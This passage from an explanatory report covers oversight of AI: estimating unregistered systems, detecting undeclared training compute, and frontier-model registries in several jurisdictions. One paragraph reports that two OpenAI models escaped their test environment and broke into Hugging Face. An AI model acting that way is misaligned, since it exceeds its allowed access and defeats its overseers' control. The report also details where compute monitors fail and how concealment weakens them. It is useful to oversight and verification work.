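*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) comes closer. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while repeatedly shutting down and restarting the programs that passed on the logs. A separate, complete record showed how many actions the agents had taken. Theodoro estimated that number by comparing actions in the logs with actions that had left a trace in the final state of the data. The estimate's 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had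 planned 300 runs but excluded 23 for technical problems, such as a laptop going to sleep. If those count as failures, the result no longer establishes the study's target success rate of 90%.

When Theodoro used only the two kinds of log, the range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, because the same interruptions affected both. DNS and proxy logs from one office network could have the same weakness, since a laptop away from the office may be missing from both. Purchase records and a staff survey would probably make a better pair.

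Earlier tests with simulated losses show that the method can fail badly without warning. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, the range contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before. In another test, matching records by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier reduced the success rate from 95% to 40%.

### Reporting the result beside an inventory

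Suppose the company has only the purchase and network lists to compare with its inventory. Of the 165 systems on the lists, 110 are registered. The inventory also contains 20 systems that are on neither list but that the checker has confirmed are running. These 20 are among the estimated 75 unseen systems, so about 55 running systems are missing from both lists and the inventory.

| | If the lists are independent | If the odds ratio is 3 |
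|---|---|---|
| Seen and registered | 110 | 110 |
| Seen and unregistered | 55 | 55 |
| Registered, running, but on neither list | 20 | 20 |
| Estimated unseen and unregistered | 55 (25 to 105) | 205 (120 to 345) |
| Estimated total | 240 | 390 |
| Share registered | 54% | 33% |

The ranges in brackets allow only for chance. The difference between the columns comes from the assumption about dependence, and is larger than the distance from either estimate to the bottom of its range. A report that gave only "240 systems" would leave out this difference. The report should also state the period, the matching rule, and which kinds of system could not have appeared on either list.

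The company can add the 55 seen but unregistered systems to its inventory now because it knows what they are, but it still has to find the systems that every source missed before it can register them. With the 55 added, the inventory would contain 185 running systems, which is 77% of the estimated total if the lists are independent and 47% if the odds ratio is 3.

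## Finding undeclared computing capacity

The checks described so far require access to one organisation's invoices, networks or staff. A government that wants to know whether anyone is secretly training a very large AI model may not know which organisation to ask. It can instead look for the large quantities of specialised chips and electricity that such training needs.

Computing hardware is easier to account for than software. A chip comes from one of a few factories, can be in only one place at a time, and draws power and gives off heat while it works. This makes chips the closest equivalent in AI to the uranium that nuclear inspectors track.

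Chips and electricity use reveal computing capacity, not individual AI systems. Ten thousand chips might run one model or a thousand, and an office chatbot that runs on its supplier's computers hardly changes the office's electricity bill. This sampling frame is useful only for work that needs many chips, especially training frontier models, which are among the most capable.

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. They often measure capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Parshall assumes that an H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. One chip would therefore perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in two years, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 2,000 H100s for two years.

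### Counting the chips

Manufacturers have made about 20.2 million AI chips for data centres, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of ways to verify international agreements on AI. The figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that also estimates who owns the chips:

| Owner | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified companies | 15.7 million | 78% |
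| Chinese companies, as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Others, some of them unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch had identified the data centres that house about 15% of the chips, or roughly 3 million. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, so most of the other 85% are probably in ordinary data centres that it hadn't catalogued.

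If inspectors sampled only from those data centres, which hold 15% of all chips, and found nothing wrong in 300 checks, up to about 85% of all chips could still be undeclared. If the identified companies also had to disclose where their chips were, coverage could rise to 78%, and 300 checks that found nothing wrong would lower the maximum undeclared share to about 23%.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains how the group makes these estimates. Epoch starts from chipmakers' revenue and divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports. When an AI developer rents chips, Epoch counts them under the cloud company that owns them. Its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, so Epoch can count a chip weeks or months before anyone switches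 it on.

The count covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, which Epoch AI believes make up the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put their combined capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a figure that dates from 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The 15 million figure measures computing power, so it can't be compared directly with the 20.2 million, which counts chips. In September 2026 Epoch AI also began estimating who uses the capacity, starting with five large developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

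Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without an identified owner, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, because on Parshall's assumptions 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in two years, so a million would be enough for fifty such runs. A 1% error in the worldwide total would be 202,000 chips, enough for ten.

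A count based on the manufacturers' own records could be much more exact than an outsider's estimate from revenue. Few companies would have to take part, because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Governments would then need to search for hidden sites only to find chips sold before tracking began.

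### What satellites can find

A large data centre is visible from space, mainly because of its cooling equipment. Joshua Clymer built a classifier in 2025 to pick out data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, on known facilities, it found every one with a power capacity above 10 megawatts (MW) but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

Four misses are too few to show that satellites can't find small sites. If the classifier had a 50% chance of recognising each site, it would miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that their limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

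Cooling equipment is an independent reason to expect that data centres below 10 MW will be hard to detect. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery but only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Just 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building looks unusual. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

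Koopmanschap and Barten infer that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that each draws about one kilowatt (kW), or 10 megawatts (MW) in total. Parshall allows more power for cooling and estimates about 1.6 kW per H100, which would put the 10 MW limit at roughly 6,000 chips. With Nvidia's more efficient liquid-cooled servers, 10 MW would support about 10,700 H100-equivalents. If the limit depends on power and cooling, sites will be able to hold more computing capacity without being detected as chips become more efficient.

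A satellite search produces a list of buildings to compare with the declared ones. This is manageable with a threshold of 10 MW, since a 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above that size at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. The same estimate gave 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. With either threshold, someone still has to find out what each building contains, because a picture of its roof doesn't show whether the servers inside have AI chips.

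### Sixteen chips on the electricity grid

Developers usually train a large model in one place, because the chips exchange results after every step. Newer methods let separate groups of chips train their own copies of the model and combine the results occasionally. Parshall asks whether electricity records could reveal a training run spread over many small sites in the United States.

The smallest group in the analysis has 16 H100s. This is roughly the largest group that would be exempt from registration under a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI. A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kW and typically draws about 80% of that, so two servers need about 16 kW. Cooling adds roughly 60%, which brings the total to about 26 kW, drawn continuously, compared with 1.2 kW for an average American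 household.

A group of chips with its own electricity meter would be conspicuous. About 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average, but most use much less at night than during the day. Parshall divides each building's average use by its peak. The ratio is close to 1 for a group of chips that never stops. In a set of 796 measured buildings that average at least 50 kW, only six had a ratio above 0.9 in a typical month.

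If that share held nationally, around 3,700 buildings of this size would look like a group of AI chips, and inspectors could visit them all. But the measured buildings were not a random sample, and most were university or public buildings.

Electricity companies already find hidden users of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that this involved some 4,000 sites using 20 to 40 kW each. The utility, BC Hydro, says its smart-meter programme cut the theft by more than 80%. A utility can therefore trace loads of 26 kW, but BC Hydro was looking for stolen electricity, and an undeclared AI site that paid its bill would not show up as theft.

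### How many sites to inspect

Electricity records are less informative about sites that already use a lot of power. Parshall assumes that the records can rule out any site that averages less than about 128 kW, which is five times the load of a group of 16 chips. This leaves about 235,000 sites that could host such a group, and inspectors would have to visit a random sample of them.

A two-year run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 such groups. Using the formula for small populations from the section on random samples, about 2,650 inspections a year would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one group before the run ends. If all the groups were in place from the start, inspectors would have about a 50% chance of finding one within six months.

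The number changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Training run and assumptions | Inspections a year |
|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, groups of 16, every visit succeeds | 2,649 |
| Same, but a visit finds the chips half the time | 5,297 |
| 10^26 FLOP, size of the groups unknown | 6,748 |
| 10^25 FLOP, groups of 16, every visit succeeds | 24,112 |
| 10^27 FLOP, groups of 16, every visit succeeds | 267 |

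The first row assumes that the inspectors know what size of group to look for. If they don't, they also have to cover the sites that could hold larger groups, so the number rises to 6,748. Larger groups are easier to find because few sites could power them. A single group of 2,048 chips could complete the run, but fewer than a thousand sites could host it, so 329 inspections a year would be enough.

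Small training runs are the hardest to find. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 13 groups of 16 chips, so the inspectors have to visit about a fifth of all possible hosts over the two years. The MIRI draft would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. On Parshall's assumptions, two groups could complete a run of that size, so the same formula gives about 91,000 inspections a year.

For comparison, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration makes about 30,000 workplace inspections a year. The Spanish electricity company Endesa made about 428,000 inspections in 2024 to look for fraud. Checking a meter is probably much quicker than searching a factory for a few racks of servers, so the Spanish figure doesn't show that inspectors could search hundreds of thousands of sites.

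Parshall chose two years because, if a treaty slowed progress in AI, a later run with better hardware and methods would overtake any run longer than that. At the current pace of progress, the limit would be about four and a half months. To finish in that time, the run would need about 700 groups instead of 130, but inspectors would still need to make about 2,600 visits a year.

### Weak points in the estimate

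Parshall discloses that AI wrote the paper's appendices. The 5,297 and the figures below on misses and false alarms come from them. The 5,297 follows from the formula, but the other figures come from tests on data and are harder to check.

The inspection counts assume that electricity records reveal every group of chips at the smaller sites, which use one to five times as much electricity as the group. Parshall tested this assumption with the simplest possible screen, which flags a meter if its monthly consumption rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. Parshall added the load of one group to the data from each of 804 meters at 14 sites, mostly campuses.

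When the results are weighted to match US electricity customers, the screen missed 17% to 26% of the groups. This range includes roughly a million customers. If the screen misses about a fifth of the groups there, Parshall in effect adds 200,000 customers to the 235,000 possible hosts. The number of random inspections needed for groups of 16 chips then rises from 2,649 to about 5,000 a year. If a visit also succeeds only half the time, the number rises to about 10,000.

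The screen also flagged 17 of the 804 meters when no chips had been added. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 20,000 of the million customers, and someone would have to visit or otherwise clear each one. These checks would add to the inspection counts, which cover only the random visits. A stricter version flagged only four of the 17, but it missed about half or more of the groups the first version caught.

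Parshall also tried to detect training directly from its regular pulse of power use, by adding the recorded power use of training jobs to real measurements from two research campuses. The pulse was often clear at a single building's meter but lost further up the grid, where many other loads switch on and off.

False alarms were a bigger problem. At one campus, a standard statistical threshold should have produced false alarms in 0.12 of 120 hours, but it produced them in between 37 and 110. Thresholds based on each meter's own history did much better, with about one alarm a day in most tests. Across the country's 200,000 power lines, that rate would still produce the millions of alarms a month mentioned earlier. It would have to be six million times lower to produce one a month.

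The analysis also leaves out sites that generate their own power, and it assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity data. That assumption is reasonable for a government looking for private companies' undeclared capacity on its own territory, but a foreign government would depend on records that the inspected state controls.

### Sampling chips at declared sites

Even if a data centre is declared, its owner may not have declared everything it does there. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes to test this by inspecting a random sample of chips. The procedure has four steps:

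1. Software built into each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory.
2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors draw chips at random from a list of everything the owner has. They check each chip's serial number, read its fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
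4. The owner produces the training record that matches each fingerprint, and the two sides check that this training would really have led to it.

The inspectors start from the fingerprints and look for matching records, which auditors call floor-to-book testing. A fingerprint without a matching record points to a training run that the owner left out.

The number of chips to inspect follows from the same arithmetic as before. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 4,000 of them for a year, which at full speed is enough for about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Each chip records a fingerprint every ten days on average, at random times, so over a 30-day inspection period the chance that it has recorded at least one is

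1 − e^(−3) = 95%

A randomly drawn chip therefore reveals the run with a probability of 4% × 95%, or 3.8%. For a 90% chance of catching the run, the inspectors need to check about 60 chips over the year. Shavit gives these numbers for other cases:

| Size of training run | Checks a year, owner with 100,000 chips | Checks a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,980 | 299,000 |
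| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

If the law allows runs up to a certain size, fingerprints from the early part of a run don't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped before exceeding the limit. Shavit's guarantee therefore applies only to runs that reach at least twice the limit.

The last column treats all the chips in the world as if they had one owner, in case several companies secretly share a run. Assuming faster chips than today's H100, Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere on Earth, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. But the estimate assumes ten million chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten already count twice that many.

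Sixty checks are far fewer than Parshall's 2,650 a year because the inspectors start from a list of chips instead of a list of buildings that might contain some. But undeclared chips are not on the chip list. Shavit acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Some might be impossible to upgrade or even locate.

The procedure is also only a design. One unsolved problem is that the same chips can do other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for the software to detect whether a chip was training a model, and until there is one, some chips would have to be exempt.

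### Telling training from other uses

Later research suggests that power use could help with this. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so a data centre's power use rises and falls about once a second. During inference, when chips answer users' questions, requests arrive at irregular times, so power use has no steady rhythm.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for this rhythm with a meter on the facility's power supply. The inspectors would own the meter, so they wouldn't have to trust the chips or the operator. Detecting training matters because someone could declare a data centre for inference and use it to train a model that appears on no list.

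The rhythm is hard to follow because it drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or a network link gets congested. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of measurements into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and works out how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames that gives the highest score:

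V = (total strength along the path − number of frequency steps it takes) / 36

Strength here is the logarithm of the power at a frequency divided by the typical power in that frame. A real rhythm gives a path that is strong throughout and changes frequency slowly. Random fluctuations can be strong in any one frame, but a path that follows them loses points each time it jumps from one to the next.

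The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute periods without a large training run would raise a false alarm. In simulations of operators who did not try to hide, the method detected training in 96% to 100% of periods, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. The detection rate of a simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency fell from 98% to 23% with moderate drift. The meter must take at least two readings a second, whereas the smart meters in Parshall's analysis record consumption every 15 minutes or every hour.

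A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, applied to every five-minute period, would raise about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues reduce them by adding up the evidence over time. Their combined test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

All of these detection rates come from simulated data. The simulation of training uses published measurements, but the researchers built the simulation of inference themselves and haven't compared it with a real data centre. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, there will be more false alarms. They expect some kinds of inference to be more regular, such as answering a large batch of stored questions in one go.

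Tests on real hardware have been encouraging, but they measured power much closer to the chips than a building's meter does. In one test, cited by Kimpson and colleagues, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a very fast probe around a chip's power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Putting a probe on every chip would be much more intrusive than using one meter for the building.

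The recorded training jobs that Parshall used repeated every 10 to 16 seconds, much more slowly than the cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds that Kimpson and colleagues searched for. Those jobs ran on only 8 or 16 chips, and large runs may well have shorter cycles. Searching for slower cycles as well would require longer frames.

The rhythm that the meter detects doesn't always come from training. Repetitive scientific calculations and the chips' power controls can produce the same pattern. The method also can't measure the size of a training run, so a small, permitted run would set off an alarm. An alarm would therefore be a reason to ask the operator for records or to inspect chips using the method Shavit proposes.

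### What other kinds of evidence add

Since each method has large gaps, proposals for international agreements usually combine several. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them:

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Inspectors on site | 7 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Monitoring of power consumption | 5 |
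| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 4 |
| Financial intelligence | 2 |

Most of the eight proposals focus on chips that inspectors already know about. Two include no measure for finding hidden chips, although Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the part most likely to fail as dangerous models come to need less computing.

Inspectors can check a company's declaration against its suppliers' records, which are useful because the company doesn't write them. If a manufacturer's records show that it delivered 40,000 chips to a company that declares 35,000, inspectors can ask about the other 5,000, which the company may have resold, scrapped or left out of its declaration. Auditors use shipping documents the same way. This check works less well when chips have been resold several times, because every seller has to keep honest records.

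Whistleblowers can reveal what a site is used for, which satellite images and sales records don't show. Parshall estimates that a group of 16 chips needs a technician's visit about once a year, so a run with 130 groups would occupy one or two technicians full-time. Electricians, internet providers and people who work at the sites might also notice something. If one person at each of the 130 sites independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 73%, compared with 1% for a single site.

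The measures also differ in how much co-operation they need. A government can use satellites without asking anyone. Flights over a site need access to the airspace, power records need the electricity company's help, and inspectors need permission to enter. Koopmanschap and Barten looked only at what is technically possible, so they don't say whether states would agree to these measures or how two rival states would check each other's enforcement.

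Deliberate concealment makes every method less likely to succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. However, the simulated power meter still detected at least 87% of disguised training runs within a day.

Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination if they fail for different reasons. Suppose satellites have a 60% chance of finding a certain large site, suppliers' records 50% and whistleblowers 30%. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%. But a small site has less cooling equipment, fewer chips to trace and fewer staff, so all three chances are lower. If each were 5%, the chance that at least one succeeds would be only about 14%.

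## National registries of frontier models

A government can learn from data on chips and electricity that someone has the capacity to train a very large model, but not which models exist. It can find that out by requiring developers to report to a registry. The EU, China and several US states have passed reporting laws, though most of these laws don't produce a list of models.

### What developers have to report

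The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a registry of frontier models. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and presumes that one poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and after six months the provider can ask it to reassess. Article 52 of the Act (reproduced online by the law firm Hannes Snellman) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The article sets no date for the first list. It also protects trade secrets, so the public list may be shorter than the Commission's own.

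The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer that deploys a new frontier model to post a report on its own website with details such as the release date and intended uses. The law defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It creates no register of these models, so anyone who wants a list has to collect the reports from developers' websites. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally. These summaries are confidential.

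New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027 and adds a registry of companies, not models. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a developer above the same revenue threshold may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The state will then publish a list of the companies that have filed, which will not show how many frontier models each one has. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November 2026 and that an Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027.

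China announced a registry of algorithms in 2021 and later extended it to generative AI. As McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Model Registries*, developers of algorithms that generate content, or that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, must file within ten days of publication. They submit a self-assessment and basic facts such as the provider's name and the area of application. The regulator publishes the names of generative AI services that have completed filing. But the registry counts services offered to the public rather than models, so it can require separate entries for two products built on the same model and does not cover models used only inside a laboratory.

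A 2023 US executive order required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The White House said in August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it. The review will apply only to closed models, whose developers control access, according to AFP's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), which cites the news outlet Axios. The review would not cover models that anyone can download.

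Registries of models differ from lists of high-risk applications. The EU will also require providers to register AI systems used for certain sensitive purposes in fields like education, law enforcement and migration. That list can include a small program that grades exams but might omit a far more capable general-purpose model. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for most such systems, and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Comparing a list of high-risk applications with a registry of frontier models would be a poor test of whether either is complete.

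### A proposal for a fuller registry

McKernon and colleagues want every national government to keep a registry of frontier models. Developers would register a model before deploying it and check the entry twice a year. The entry would include the model's size, the computation and data used to train it, its general design, the hardware, the security measures, and the results of any tests. Developers would only have to report this information and would not need a licence.

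Supporters of a national registry acknowledge three objections. Details of a model's design and training data are commercially valuable, and some could help people build dangerous models without knowing how to do so safely. A registry also takes up the time of developers and of the officials who run it. And developers have good reasons not to report their models, since registering one may lead to further regulation.

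To limit the cost of registration, McKernon and colleagues would ask mainly for information that developers already have and let them register related models as one family. This seems reasonable for companies that can afford a frontier training run but, as McKernon and colleagues recognise, is less convincing if small companies reach the threshold too.

One proposal is to keep the registry largely confidential for security, but this makes it harder to test, because outsiders can't look up a model in a registry they can't see. A government could avoid much of this conflict by publishing only each model's name and developer and keeping the technical details secret. It could then let a few auditors see the full entries.

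To make developers report, the proposal would fine them a percentage of annual turnover and require business customers to verify that a model is registered. The second measure would help find missing entries, because every careful customer would check a running model against the list. Checks in other industries often start from the registry instead. In the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, for example, inspectors confirm what registered laboratories have disclosed, which does not reveal a laboratory that never registered. Customer checks would still miss a model that only its developer uses, and the proposal requires registration only before public deployment.

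### One missing model in forty

The share of models missing from a registry is a poor measure for frontier models because it counts every model equally. If a country has 40 frontier models and its registry lists 39, the registry is 97.5% complete. A large company might be content with that figure for its own inventory, but the model missing from the registry could be the country's most capable.

Sampling also saves little work. If one of the 40 models is unregistered, an inspector has to check 38 of them for a 95% chance of finding it, by the exact calculation for small populations. If two are unregistered, the inspector has to check 31 for the same chance of finding at least one. The inspector also needs a list of all 40 models to draw a random sample, and could compare that whole list with the registry instead.

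The difficult part is building the list of models to check against the registry. Suppose there are 40 models, and an inspector knows of 36 and finds them all in the registry. The other four could all be unregistered, and further checks on the 36 would not reveal this. Another source that named two of the four would be more useful than those checks.

Comparing the overlap between sources is also less useful with so few models. Suppose one source lists 30 models and another lists 24, with 20 on both. The capture-recapture estimate is 36 models in total, two more than the sources found between them. But the 95% range for the number of unseen models runs from zero to about 13, even if the sources are independent. For frontier models they probably aren't, because both are likely to miss a model that its developer has never mentioned. An inspector would do better to follow up each lead individually.

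### Sources for an outside count

Five kinds of source could contribute to a near-full count:

| Source | Released model | Model used only inside a laboratory | Foreign model that people download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages and interfaces | name, provider and date | nothing | name and usually the files |
| Epoch AI's model database | estimate of training FLOP | usually nothing | estimate, often a better one |
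| Cloud and chip records | capacity available to the developer | capacity that known models don't explain | little, if the chips are abroad |
| Company documents | safety and technical reports | occasional hints, such as incident reports | technical report, if there is one |
| Staff disclosures | rarely necessary | possibly the model itself | unlikely to reach the regulator |

Released models are the easiest case because developers want customers to find them. Many developers let other programs use their models through an API, which often includes a list of model names that an inspector could copy every day. The inspector then has to establish whether the reporting rule covers each model.

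Besides counting chips, Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models with estimates of their training FLOP. If a developer has published enough details, the estimate can come from a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count toward its training compute. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's and New York's.

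Many developers don't publish these numbers, so outsiders must infer them from the hardware or from what the model can do. If the estimate in this example is uncertain by a factor of three either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26. The EU's rule would still apply, but an outsider couldn't tell whether California's did. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and aim for ones that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

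**A stronger model used only inside a laboratory** In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who was responsible for the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

It isn't clear that the EU's rules require developers to report such models. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese news site, notes that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But the duty to notify can start once a provider knows that a model will cross the threshold, which may be well before its release. A company that intends to sell the model later is therefore more likely to have to notify than one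 that intends to keep it in-house.

California and New York cover internal use through summaries of risk assessments. California's law doesn't explicitly require developers to name or count the models in a summary, so a developer could perhaps describe three internal models in one document. The public can't see these summaries. In California, letting outsiders use a model mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so the developer doesn't have to publish a report at that stage.

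Chip records can show that a developer had enough computing capacity to train an unknown model. Under Parshall's assumptions for hidden training runs, a developer with 200,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in half a year. If its released models account for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, four-fifths of the capacity went to something else. The developer might have used it to answer customers' questions, run thousands of small experiments or train a model unknown to outsiders. An inspector would need the developer's own records to tell which.

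Staff may be the best source in this case, but California's new whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the servers would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no such protection, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

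Another way to find internal models would be to ask developers which models they use for their own research. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a similar proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation. A company that had to state which model writes its training code might name one it has never released.

An inspector can usually easily find a model that was trained abroad and downloaded, because its developer has put the files online publicly. The inspector can also get the model's size from the files, which makes the FLOP easier to estimate. Making someone register the model is harder.

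The AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But a developer with no office, staff or sales in the EU may ignore a fine. In California, a company that only runs the downloaded model doesn't count as a frontier developer, because someone else trained it. McKernon and colleagues' rule for customers could help here, since a bank or hospital would have to check whether the model was registered before using it. The rule would not affect a criminal or a private person with a powerful computer.

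One registry entry can cover the model however many people download it. But the entry won't show who is running a copy, or where.

### What counts as one model

The number of models depends on what is counted, as it does in a company. Suppose a developer does one large training run and saves 200 intermediate versions, called checkpoints. It then releases a chat version and a coding version, and outsiders publish 3,000 fine-tuned copies, which have had some extra training for a particular purpose. New York's list would have one entry, for the developer, and a registry of model families would also have one. California's rules would probably lead to two public reports. A list of every separate file would have 3,202 entries.

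Checkpoints rarely need separate entries, because most are never used outside the training run. But a checkpoint can be as capable as the finished product and may not yet have had safety training. To account for this, a registry's operator could list the training run as soon as it crosses the threshold and ask which of its checkpoints are in use.

Developers have considerable influence over when a modified model counts as a new one. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified version", and each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides what is substantial. Two companies could make the same change and reach different conclusions, so an outsider would have to read each company's framework before counting a missing report as an omission.

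Fine-tuning can also produce a frontier model that nobody has to report. To decide whether a model is a frontier model, California adds the FLOP used in any later fine-tuning to those used in the original training. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. The result is a frontier model. But the law seems to count the start-up as a frontier developer only if its own training exceeded the threshold, and 10^22 FLOP is far below it. The original developer has no duty to report the start-up's model. This matters if the fine-tuning removed the safeguards.

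### Capable models below the threshold

A developer can train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Suppose the stronger model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Another company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, one trillion of which are the stronger model's answers. By the formula above, this training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the answers might take another 10^24. Even if both are counted, the new model is below the EU's threshold and far below California's, although it may be nearly as good as the stronger model at some tasks.

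The AI Act's introduction counts the FLOP used to generate artificial training data towards the total, but California's definition doesn't mention them. Neither text counts the FLOP used to train the stronger model that generated the data. Counting them would be difficult, since much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models.

Better training methods have a similar effect. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today will be matched next year by one that takes about 7.5 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. A registry can therefore be complete under its own rule and still omit more and more models of a kind it used to cover.

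McKernon and colleagues therefore suggest separate criteria for a model's size, training data and FLOP, and special treatment for models trained for high-risk fields such as biotechnology. They would prefer to test what models can do, but in 2024 they considered such tests inadequate. They also proposed setting the initial threshold just above the most capable models of the time, which would have left every existing model off the registry. The Commission can designate models on other grounds, so it can include those below a FLOP threshold if it knows about them.

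The revenue threshold in the American laws leaves a different gap. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, train a model with 10^27 FLOP and sell nothing. With no revenue and no large affiliates, it would not have to register in New York or send either state a summary of the risks of internal use. It would have to publish a report only if it deployed the model. Until then, officials in either state would learn of the model only through a serious safety incident.

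### Looking behind a filing

The EU has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

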